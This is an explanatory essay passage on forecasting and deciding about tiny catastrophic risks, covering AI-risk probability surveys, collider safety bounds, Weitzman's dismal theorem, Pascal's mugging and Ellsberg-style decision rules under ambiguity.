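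A forecaster who perfectly judges the chances of lottery wins and lightning strikes hasn't shown that she can judge the chance of losing control of AI. The lack of similar events is therefore a much more serious obstacle to checking such forecasts than the scoring rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages caution, because anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They think an unsure forecaster should therefore report the upper end of her range. But they also say in a footnote that she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, she should say 1%. That is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so the incentive is a distortion only if readers mistake the mean for a typical value.

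### The case for stating numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who helped to run the institute's studies before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, answered that critics rely on forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Readers can't judge either claim without some idea of how large these effects would be. The two critics also come close to giving a figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They said this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies that an optimist's estimate would be about 0.015%.

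Karger defends the numbers in a similar way. He argues that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but witnesses seldom say how large they think the risks are. He compares the tournament to surveys of expected inflation, which give economists a shared starting point and show how opinion changes over the years. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events, and that both groups' figures may be too high or too low.

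Numbers also make inconsistent estimates easier to catch, as Hickman's own example shows. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, so his starting estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if he had said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

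She also points to the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when newspapers and magazines published contradictory predictions. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. This example supports forecasting wars, which have happened many times and where a forecast can be checked within a few months. It gives less support to forecasts of extinction, because nobody could learn afterward whether a rising figure reflected real danger or only the forecasters' mood.

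Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may use such forecasts, and that governments may use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build up a track record. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can justify to those people. This objection is about what governments may do with a probability, so it could be right even if Hickman is right that people should state one.

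### When 5% becomes 1 in 20 million

How researchers ask for a small probability can affect the answer more than whom they ask. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction by AI. A follow-up survey gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". One reader of the announcement noticed that the new estimates were six orders of magnitude lower, a drop equivalent to going from 5% to 1 in 20 million.

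People who write percentages may be drawn towards whole numbers from 1 to 99. Research on how people read risks suggests another reason the form of the answer could affect estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", although the two are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" will then need to give a lower probability in the "1 in X" form. But the follow-up survey changed the examples as well as the form of the answer, and including lightning strikes may have lowered the answers. Another reader proposed separating the two effects by pairing each form with both common and rare examples.

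An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts had thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but if the form of the question shifted the superforecasters' answers by even a factor of 1,000, their estimate of 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

Even experts' forecasts can depend on how a question is asked. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked AI experts about future advances in two ways. They asked either when an event would reach a given chance of having happened, such as 50%, or how likely it was to happen within a given time, such as 25 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but on every forecast the answers differed depending on which one the experts saw. The researchers averaged the two sets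 of answers, but the average doesn't show which set was closer to what the experts believed.

Estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable, according to Avital Morris and her colleagues at the institute, because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The researchers plan to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about such events, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. They may also ask people to compare a risk with a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. One reader expected most errors to be overestimates, since someone who believes the probability is 0.000001% might easily write 0.001%, and few people would make the opposite mistake.

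### Different meanings of catastrophe

The wording of the event matters as much as the form of the answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations took no further measures against them. With practical safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and all 24 more than 5%.

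The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The tournament's experts gave a similar figure, 20%, for a catastrophe by 2100, but they were answering a different question.

| Study | What counted | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
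| 2023 collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a comparable scale | Late 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold was about 800 times higher than a million deaths. The financial threshold is lower still. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but did not threaten civilisation. An expert could therefore consistently give a 20% chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study and a tiny chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally serious. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas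 the tournament reported medians.

Readers can't add the 24 probabilities together because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more if the 18 highest risks were independent, but only 21.5% if every catastrophe on the list also counted under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. But most of the experts will live to see the deadline for these forecasts, unlike the deadline for the 2100 forecasts.

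## Expected loss, fat tails and tiny probabilities

People usually multiply a probability, or a ceiling on one, by what they stand to lose. Dar and colleagues argued from the number of supernovae that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in its ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got a ceiling of 120 expected deaths. The ceilings based on the Moon's survival range from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, which gives between about an eighth of an expected death and 60,000. *New Scientist* quoted Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, as calling this multiplication "absurd".

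Kent defended it with two common assumptions about risk. The first is that people are risk-averse, so a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. The second is that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad for society as one. Together these imply that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent thought Brookhaven would clearly never have got permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. An American can reasonably ignore a similar chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year, but that attack would not also kill everyone else.

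### How small is small enough?

Kent looked for an acceptable limit in rules that governments already applied. British guidance on nuclear waste told the operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. An accident there might kill about five people. An accident that kills six billion is more than a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require its probability to be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Dar and colleagues' ceiling works out at 2 in a billion per year, two million times that figure.

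A critic could instead read the guidance as a limit on the danger to each person, because its figures apply to the individuals most at risk from the site. RHIC then passes easily, because 2 in a billion is 500 times lower than one in a million. The two readings agree when an accident can kill only a handful of people, which is the case the regulators had in mind, but they differ by a factor of a billion when it could kill everyone. The guidance doesn't specify which reading to use.

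Kent's limit becomes far stricter if future lives count. He supposed that ten billion people at a time might live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are at stake today, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² per year. He admitted that this was controversial, since it isn't clear who suffers the loss when people are never born. He asked readers whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who says yes values future lives highly, because the number of immediate deaths is almost the same in both cases.

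No safety argument could meet the stricter limit of 10⁻²². Even with very generous assumptions about error, the figure for the LHC is 10⁻¹⁸, which is ten thousand times too high. Kent considered the complaint that such limits are utopian and would stop many ordinary activities. He replied that nobody had seriously tried to meet them, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the upper bounds on the risk at RHIC. He also accepted that the policy would need rethinking if nobody could apply it consistently, which seems to be the case for the 10⁻²² limit.

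Another objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of the experiment. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves lives, and the chance of that needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. A 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 1.2 million people would offset 120 expected deaths. Kent granted part of this, though he noted that unforeseen discoveries can also do harm. But someone who argues that the benefits outweigh the risk is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible, which is what the physicists had told the public. Kent also considered the view that a species, like a person, may prefer an interesting life to the safest one. He answered that nearly everyone cares about preventing deaths, while people disagree about most other values.

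Some of the people who made policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, discussed comparing the new risk with natural ones. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that people would survive, the yearly risk of extinction might be one in a billion. The "asteroid test" accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than that. Dar and colleagues' main ceiling on the risk is twice the limit, so it narrowly fails. Kent thought the test unsound anyway. An industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk can't be excused on the grounds that everyone alive will die within about 120 years. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk isn't a fixed minimum.

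### When the expected loss is infinite

Kent's calculation involves a single disaster of known size. If a disaster could be any size, the expected loss is a sum over all the possible sizes, and that sum may be infinite. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of losing 10, a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase in the loss made it 30 times rarer instead of ten times, the possibilities would add 1, then a third, then a ninth, and so on, and the total would be 1.5.

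In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that limited knowledge tends to produce an expected loss dominated by unlikely, extreme outcomes. His argument concerns the tails of a distribution, the regions far from the average. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probabilities fall at least exponentially as outcomes get more extreme, while in a fat tail they fall more slowly.

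Doubt about a thin-tailed distribution can fatten its tail. If something follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it falls 10 or more below its average is about 1 in 10²³. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, the chance of such a fall rises to about 4 in a million, and almost all of it comes from that 1% doubt. Similarly, when a safety argument puts a risk at one in a billion, most of the actual risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed. Someone who has to estimate the standard deviation from limited data should average over every value it might have. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a fat tail.

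The next step is to decide how bad the losses are. Let *C* be future consumption per person after subtracting the damage from any disaster, with today's level set at 1. Economists often measure the value of consumption using the utility function U(*C*) = *C*¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. If α is 2, a common choice, then U(*C*) = −1/*C*. Halving consumption lowers utility by one unit, and halving it again lowers utility by two more, so each halving does more harm than the last. Cutting consumption to a hundredth of today's level lowers utility by 99 units. But no increase in consumption, however large, can raise utility by more than one unit, so a fat tail of good outcomes can't make up for a fat tail of bad ones.

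Weitzman asked how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. Writing *y* for the natural logarithm of *C*, *f*(*y*) for its probability density and β for a discount on the future, the answer is

E[*M*] = β ∫ *e*⁻ᵅʸ *f*(*y*) d*y*

As consumption approaches zero, *y* falls towards minus infinity and *e*⁻ᵅʸ grows exponentially. If *f*(*y*) is a bell curve with a known spread, *f*(*y*) shrinks faster than *e*⁻ᵅʸ grows, and the integral is finite. If people have to learn the spread from *n* observations, *f*(*y*) shrinks only like a power of 1/|*y*|. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite however large *n* is. When α is above 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite for the same reason. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and showed that it doesn't depend on starting with a bell curve.

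The table gives an example with α = 2, in which average consumption equals today's and each unit below the average halves consumption. The last column multiplies the fat-tail chance of falling at least the given number of units below the average by the utility lost at that point. This product is the minimum that outcomes at least that bad can add to the expected loss.

| Units below average | Consumption left | Chance if the spread is known | Chance after ten observations | Least addition to expected loss, fat tail |
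|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 130 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,700 | 0.01 |
| 10 | About a thousandth | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 560,000 | 0.002 |
| 20 | About a millionth | 1 in 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 220 million | 0.005 |
| 50 | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10⁵⁴⁵ | 1 in 780 billion | 1,400 |

The fat tail makes severe losses much more likely, but the infinite result comes from losses that are more extreme still. The last column falls at first and passes its starting value again only when consumption is down to a few billionths of today's, far below the level at which everyone would have starved.

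### Putting a cap on the loss

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, challenged the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under Weitzman's utility function, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however unlikely the impact is, even if its probability is 10⁻¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

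Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail isn't enough by itself. If the probability density of very low consumption shrinks like *C*ᵏ, the integral for E[*M*] is finite whenever *k* + 1 is greater than α. The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is very fat or aversion to risk is very strong. He looked for such a tail in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, where output fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods. Taking *k* to be about 3, he calculated that α would have to be at least 4 for the integral to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe. But these countries could trade with and get help from a world that was still working, so their record is weak evidence about a collapse everywhere at once.

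His other objection is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If the very worst outcomes are equally likely whatever people do, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy. An infinite expected loss is therefore a reason to act only if some action makes those outcomes less likely.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agreed that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and pointed out that with a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. A limit can reverse the ranking of two simple risks in the same way. With U(*C*) = −1/*C*, a 10% chance of losing half of all consumption has an expected utility loss of 0.1, while a 1% chance of losing 99.99% of it has an expected utility loss of about 100. If any loss beyond 90% counts as no worse than 90%, the second figure drops to 0.09, and the milder, more likely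 disaster has the larger expected loss.

Weitzman had put in a limit himself, a floor under consumption below which people die. He linked it to how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's level if they value a life at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. He doubted that anyone could say what the figure should be for the whole of civilisation. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), his answer to the critics, he wrote that people obviously wouldn't pay an infinite amount, but that the finite amount they should pay depends on obscure choices about where to cut off the tail.

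Whether he is right depends on how much people know. With ten observations, as in the table, lowering the floor from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth raises the tail's contribution only from 0.002 to 0.005. With four observations, the same change raises it from about 1 to about 140. An analyst can move the floor and see whether the recommendation changes. Nordhaus suggested a similar test for building codes. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes soon stops changing how far houses should stand from a fault, planners can ignore the extreme tail. If each rarer earthquake keeps increasing the distance, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance until someone decides how bad the worst case is.

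In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, Millner (2013) classifies most criticisms of the theorem as disputes about either its relevance to policy or its assumptions. Millner also found that capping each person's loss may not be enough, because some ways of combining individual utilities make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is only finitely bad for each member. The usual formulas also work poorly for disasters that change the size of the population, which raises Kent's question about the unborn again.

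### Pascal's mugging

Expected loss also causes problems without a fat-tailed distribution, when someone simply describes an enormous stake. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in a 2007 post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. The story is almost certainly false, but if the number of victims is large enough, multiplying it by any ordinary tiny probability still gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars.

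The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance of payment at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. Anyone who reasons like this can be robbed again with a bigger promise.

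One reply is that other tiny possibilities cancel the threat. For example, a different being might punish people who give in to muggers. Ord and colleagues gave the same answer about dropping a pencil. But this works only if the opposing possibilities balance exactly, because with stakes this large even a minute difference would determine the choice.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability as the stakes rise. If one person can decide the fate of *N* others, very few people can be in that position, so the starting probability of being one of them should be roughly 1 in *N*. Multiplying that by *N* lives gives an expected loss of about one life, however large *N* is. Yudkowsky objected that if *N* is as large as 10¹⁰⁰, no evidence could convince someone who follows this rule, because the chance of having hallucinated the evidence is far greater than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

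Hanson's rule would also exactly cancel the factor of ten million that Kent's stricter limit includes for future lives. Of the 10¹⁷ people in the long future Kent considers, only one in ten million is alive now, when a collider might prevent the rest from existing, so the rule would impose a penalty of the same size. But people have excellent evidence that they are living now, so the penalty would have to apply to the assumption that so long a future is possible.

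### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any sure result. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every way of rejecting it has unwelcome consequences. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers more trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

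Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that each trade, and the whole series, is worth making. Someone who follows it gives up a sure good for an almost hopeless chance of a greater one. A timid theory implies that at least one trade is not worth making, so someone who follows it turns down a reward that may be any number of times larger to avoid a slight increase in risk. The third possibility is a theory on which each trade is worth making but the series is not. Such a theory is intransitive, meaning that it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Someone who follows it might pay to make each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

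The same reasoning applies to losses and shows the drawback of capping them. If no disaster can count as worse than ten billion deaths, a 1% chance of losing 10¹⁷ lives counts as better than a 1.001% chance of losing ten billion. Nordhaus's cap is timid in this sense. That may be acceptable, since the alternative is paying $10 trillion to guard against any asteroid at all, but people who choose a cap should know they are making a moral judgement about the largest disasters.

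### Ignoring small enough probabilities

A simpler proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men don't worry about it. A threshold lets us dismiss the mugger, but it also makes a theory timid. With a threshold of one in a million, the devil's ticket is still immensely valuable after 13,808 trades and worthless after one more.

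The worse problem is deciding what to apply the threshold to. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of causing a global catastrophe. By Buffon's standard, each can ignore its own risk. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the threshold. Risk also accumulates over time, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1% over 1,000 years. The asteroid test has the same problem, since a thousand technologies could each pass it and together be almost a thousand times as dangerous as asteroids.

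Someone can also justify ignoring a risk by splitting it into more specific events, each with a probability below the threshold. The chance of a fatal accident on a given road this year may be well above the threshold, while the chance of one in any particular second is below it.

Adding up all the risks of the same outcome before applying the threshold removes these tricks but leaves an odd jump in expected loss. Ten laboratories with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each have a combined risk just under 1 in 10,000, which counts as zero. Adding an eleventh, no more dangerous than the others, brings the total to about 1.1 in 10,000, and the expected loss among eight billion people rises from zero to about 880,000 lives. A strict threshold would also make people indifferent to removing a small risk of extinction, even for free.

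Thresholds work better as a way of saving effort. The British waste guidance let operators stop reducing a risk once it fell below 1 in a million, without treating the remaining risk as harmless. If a government decided that 1,000 laboratories together could run a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, each would be allowed an equal share of 1 in 10 million. Whether a risk fell below the threshold would then not depend on how the risks were grouped.

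### Shrinking poorly supported estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2011 post that people shouldn't take expected values literally when the evidence behind them is weak. He proposed that they combine each estimate with what they would have expected beforehand, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average, with each figure's weight equal to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation.

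For example, suppose grants of a certain size usually save about one life, with a standard deviation of one. A careful study finds that a particular grant saves five, also with a standard deviation of one. The two figures get equal weight, so the adjusted estimate is three. A speculative calculation for another grant gives 100 lives with a standard deviation of 100. It gets a weight of only about 1/10,000, so the adjusted estimate is about 1.01. With 1,000 lives and a standard deviation of 1,000, the adjusted estimate would be about 1.001. If a claim gets bigger without better evidence, the estimate therefore moves back towards the starting point, and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

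This depends on the starting distribution having a thin tail. If some grants save a million times as many lives as others, we should average the orders of magnitude. Equal weights on one life and a million lives then give a typical value of 1,000, and a grant with a large enough claimed benefit can still rank first. Karnofsky's method is a good defence against exaggeration in fields where people have seen many similar projects and know how widely the results vary. For a disaster without precedent, people also disagree about the shape of the starting distribution.

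Like doubts about a safety argument, the adjustment raises very low estimates, such as 10⁻⁴⁰ for a collider disaster, and lowers very high ones. It applies only to the raw output of a calculation. A forecaster who says 3% after considering the base rates has already made the adjustment, and a reader who adjusts her figure again counts the same doubts twice.

### Which disputed risks are tiny?

Regulators routinely work with risks of one in a million a year, so probabilities of that size don't need special treatment. The puzzles about tiny probabilities apply to colliders, where physicists' estimates are far below even the upper bounds on the risk. They also apply to the ignition of the atmosphere, if the chance was one in many trillions, as Teller said.

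They don't apply in the same way to the risks people now argue about most. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave a median chance of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6 in 100,000 a year, which is above the absolute ceiling of 1 in 100,000 that the British guidance set for harm from a nuclear waste site. Someone who accepts the sceptics' figure can worry about AI without being a fanatic. They may still decide against a costly precaution, but would have to argue that it wouldn't work or would do more harm than good. Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 30 over a century, are also too large to dismiss as a mugging. The weak point in this argument is the forecasts. If asking forecasters to answer in the form "1 in X" would lower their estimates a thousandfold, some would fall to around one in a million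 over the century.

Even when a risk is large, each person may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose a million people each give money to a research programme, and together they lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Each donor's share of that reduction is one in 10 billion, which looks like the kind of probability in Pascal's mugging. But if the programme as a whole is worth funding, it would be strange for every donor to refuse because their own share was too small.

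## Choosing without a single probability

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability. When experts' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of several hundred, a decision-maker can pick one number, use a rule that needs no probability, or work with a range of probabilities. Much of the interest in ranges goes back to a thought experiment with coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urn

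In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many reasonable people make and that no single set of probabilities can explain. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each bet on its color pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

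| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 |
| II | Black | Unknown, from 0 to 60 |
| III | Red or yellow | Unknown, from 30 to 90 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 |

According to the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, people most often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Bets I and IV have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds, while the chances for II and III depend on the unknown mix.

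Someone who prefers I to II seems to think red is more likely than black, while someone who prefers IV to III seems to think black is more likely than red. Savage's conditions for consistent choice rule out having both preferences. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, so yellow shouldn't affect either choice. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for situations like this, in which people don't know the probabilities and seem to mind not knowing them.

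Ellsberg's evidence was informal. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes a hypothetical experiment he put to well-known economists, including Paul Samuelson and Howard Raiffa. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, but that some suggest it is less common than usually assumed. In one of these, *How much ambiguity aversion?* (2012), Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the chance of drawing red at which people became indifferent between the bet with known odds and the bet with unknown odds.

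Some economists think people avoid bets with unknown odds because they suspect a trick, since anyone offering a bet in real life may know something they don't. This suspicion would be out of place with a particle collider, because nobody can manipulate the laws of physics. It makes more sense when a company asks a regulator to approve a product that the company knows better than the regulator does.

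### A committee of probabilities

Ellsberg's pattern makes sense if a set of probabilities represents a person's beliefs. Philosophers compare the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion that fits the evidence. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds, and each member gives yellow the remainder.

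Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that cautious people judge each bet by the lowest expected value that any probability distribution in the set gives it. Bet I is worth $33 because every distribution assigns red the same probability. Bet II is worth nothing because one distribution assigns black a probability of zero. Bet III is worth $33 and bet IV $67, so this rule produces the choices Ellsberg described.

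A set of probabilities can also distinguish two kinds of 50%. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of its thousands of tosses, while another may be biased and has never been tossed. Someone using a single probability would give each coin a 50% chance of heads. A set would contain only 50% for the first coin, but could run from 0% to 100% for the second. People who prefer single probabilities correctly reply that they can represent the difference too, because one more toss would barely change their estimate for the first coin but would change the other a lot. But this doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the first coin.

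Even precise figures can produce a range. Suppose a technology does harm only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is zero if the failures never coincide, 0.25% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. Reporting 0.25% without evidence of independence adds an assumption that reporting a range from 0% to 5% avoids.

### Release or delay

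Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new technology now or delay it for further study. The table gives the value of each result in arbitrary units.

| Choice | If the technology is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −10,000 |
| Delay to study it | +60 | −100 |

The figures for delay already include the value of the study. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value of release is 100 − 10,100*p*, and that of delay is 60 − 160*p*. The two are equal when 9,940*p* = 40, so *p* is about 0.4%. Release has the higher expected value when *p* is below that threshold. At 0.1%, release is worth 90 and delay 60; at 1%, release is worth −1 and delay 58.

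The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald thought it reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or are unknown. The worst outcome is −10,000 for release and −100 for delay, so the maximin choice is delay.

Savage proposed a variant called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what someone gets and the most they could have got in the same circumstances. Delay brings a regret of 40 if the technology is safe, release brings a regret of 9,900 if it is harmful, and the other two regrets are zero. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again delay.

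The two rules can lead to different choices. If a harmful release had a payoff of −120 instead of −10,000, maximin would still favour delay, because −100 is better than −120. Minimax regret would favour release, because the largest regret would be 20 for release and 40 for delay. Optimists who worry about the benefits lost through delay therefore have more reason to accept minimax regret than maximin.

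Neither rule depends on how people sort the possibilities. Dividing "harmful" into ten kinds of harm with the same payoffs would not change what either rule recommends, but someone who treats every possibility on a list as equally likely would then assign harm a higher probability. But both rules ignore what people do know about the probabilities. Every bet on Ellsberg's urn pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so maximin ranks a known two-thirds chance of winning the same as an unknown chance.

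### When the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%

Now suppose the evidence leaves the chance of harm between 0.01% and 5%. At the low end, release is worth 99 and delay is worth 60. At the high end, release is worth −405 and delay is worth 52.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Neither release nor delay meets this standard, because release has the higher expected value at the low end of the range and delay does at the high end. If the range ran from 1% to 5%, delay would meet it. Someone who prefers an option only when it meets this standard has no preference here, but doesn't necessarily think the options are equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus to either would make it the better choice, but adding 5 to the value of release would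 still leave delay with the higher expected value at the high end.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule always gives an answer. The worst expected value is −405 for release and 52 for delay, so the rule selects delay. In their 1989 paper, they derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices, much as Savage had derived single probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets certain conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value. One of the conditions weakens Savage's, and a second expresses a dislike of uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds only black and red balls in unknown numbers, and someone is indifferent between a $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on red. A half share in each bet pays $50 whichever color is drawn, and the second condition requires them to like this at least as much as either bet alone.

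The set in this theorem comes from a person's choices, so it need not match the range the evidence supports. A timid person with good evidence and a bolder one with poor evidence could both act as if the range were 0.01% to 5%.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less cautious rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst values. If *w* is the weight on the worst value, release is worth 99 − 504*w* and delay about 60 − 8*w*. Release has the higher value only if *w* is less than about 8%. With equal weights, release is worth −153 and delay 56. The rule produces the common pattern of choices in Ellsberg's bets when it is applied to their expected values and *w* is more than 50%. Most people who show that pattern would therefore prefer delay by a wide margin, if they felt the same about catastrophes as about $100 bets.

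Hurwicz's weight measures only how someone responds to not knowing where in the range the risk lies. Economists often describe it as a measure of optimism or pessimism, but people can also be optimistic because they think the whole range is lower. Someone who put all the weight on the worst end would still choose release if the range ran from 0.01% to 0.3%, and someone who put it all on the best end would still delay if the range ran from 1% to 5%. The weight also doesn't measure how people value the outcomes, such as whether they think the benefits are worth 100 or 1,000.

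Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer here as a single probability somewhere in the range, because both options get worse as the risk rises. A weight of about 4% on the worst end is equivalent to believing that the chance of harm is 0.2%. So if someone releases the technology, that choice alone may not show whether they have good evidence that the risk is 0.2% or have little evidence and a relaxed attitude to ignorance.

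### Does the worst case get too much weight?

Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If the chance of harm were one in a billion, release would have an expected value of almost exactly 100, yet maximin would still favour giving up 40 units to avoid that risk. The rule also gives no clear guidance when people can imagine a catastrophe from delay as well, such as a pandemic that the technology would have stopped, because it then compares only the two imagined disasters.

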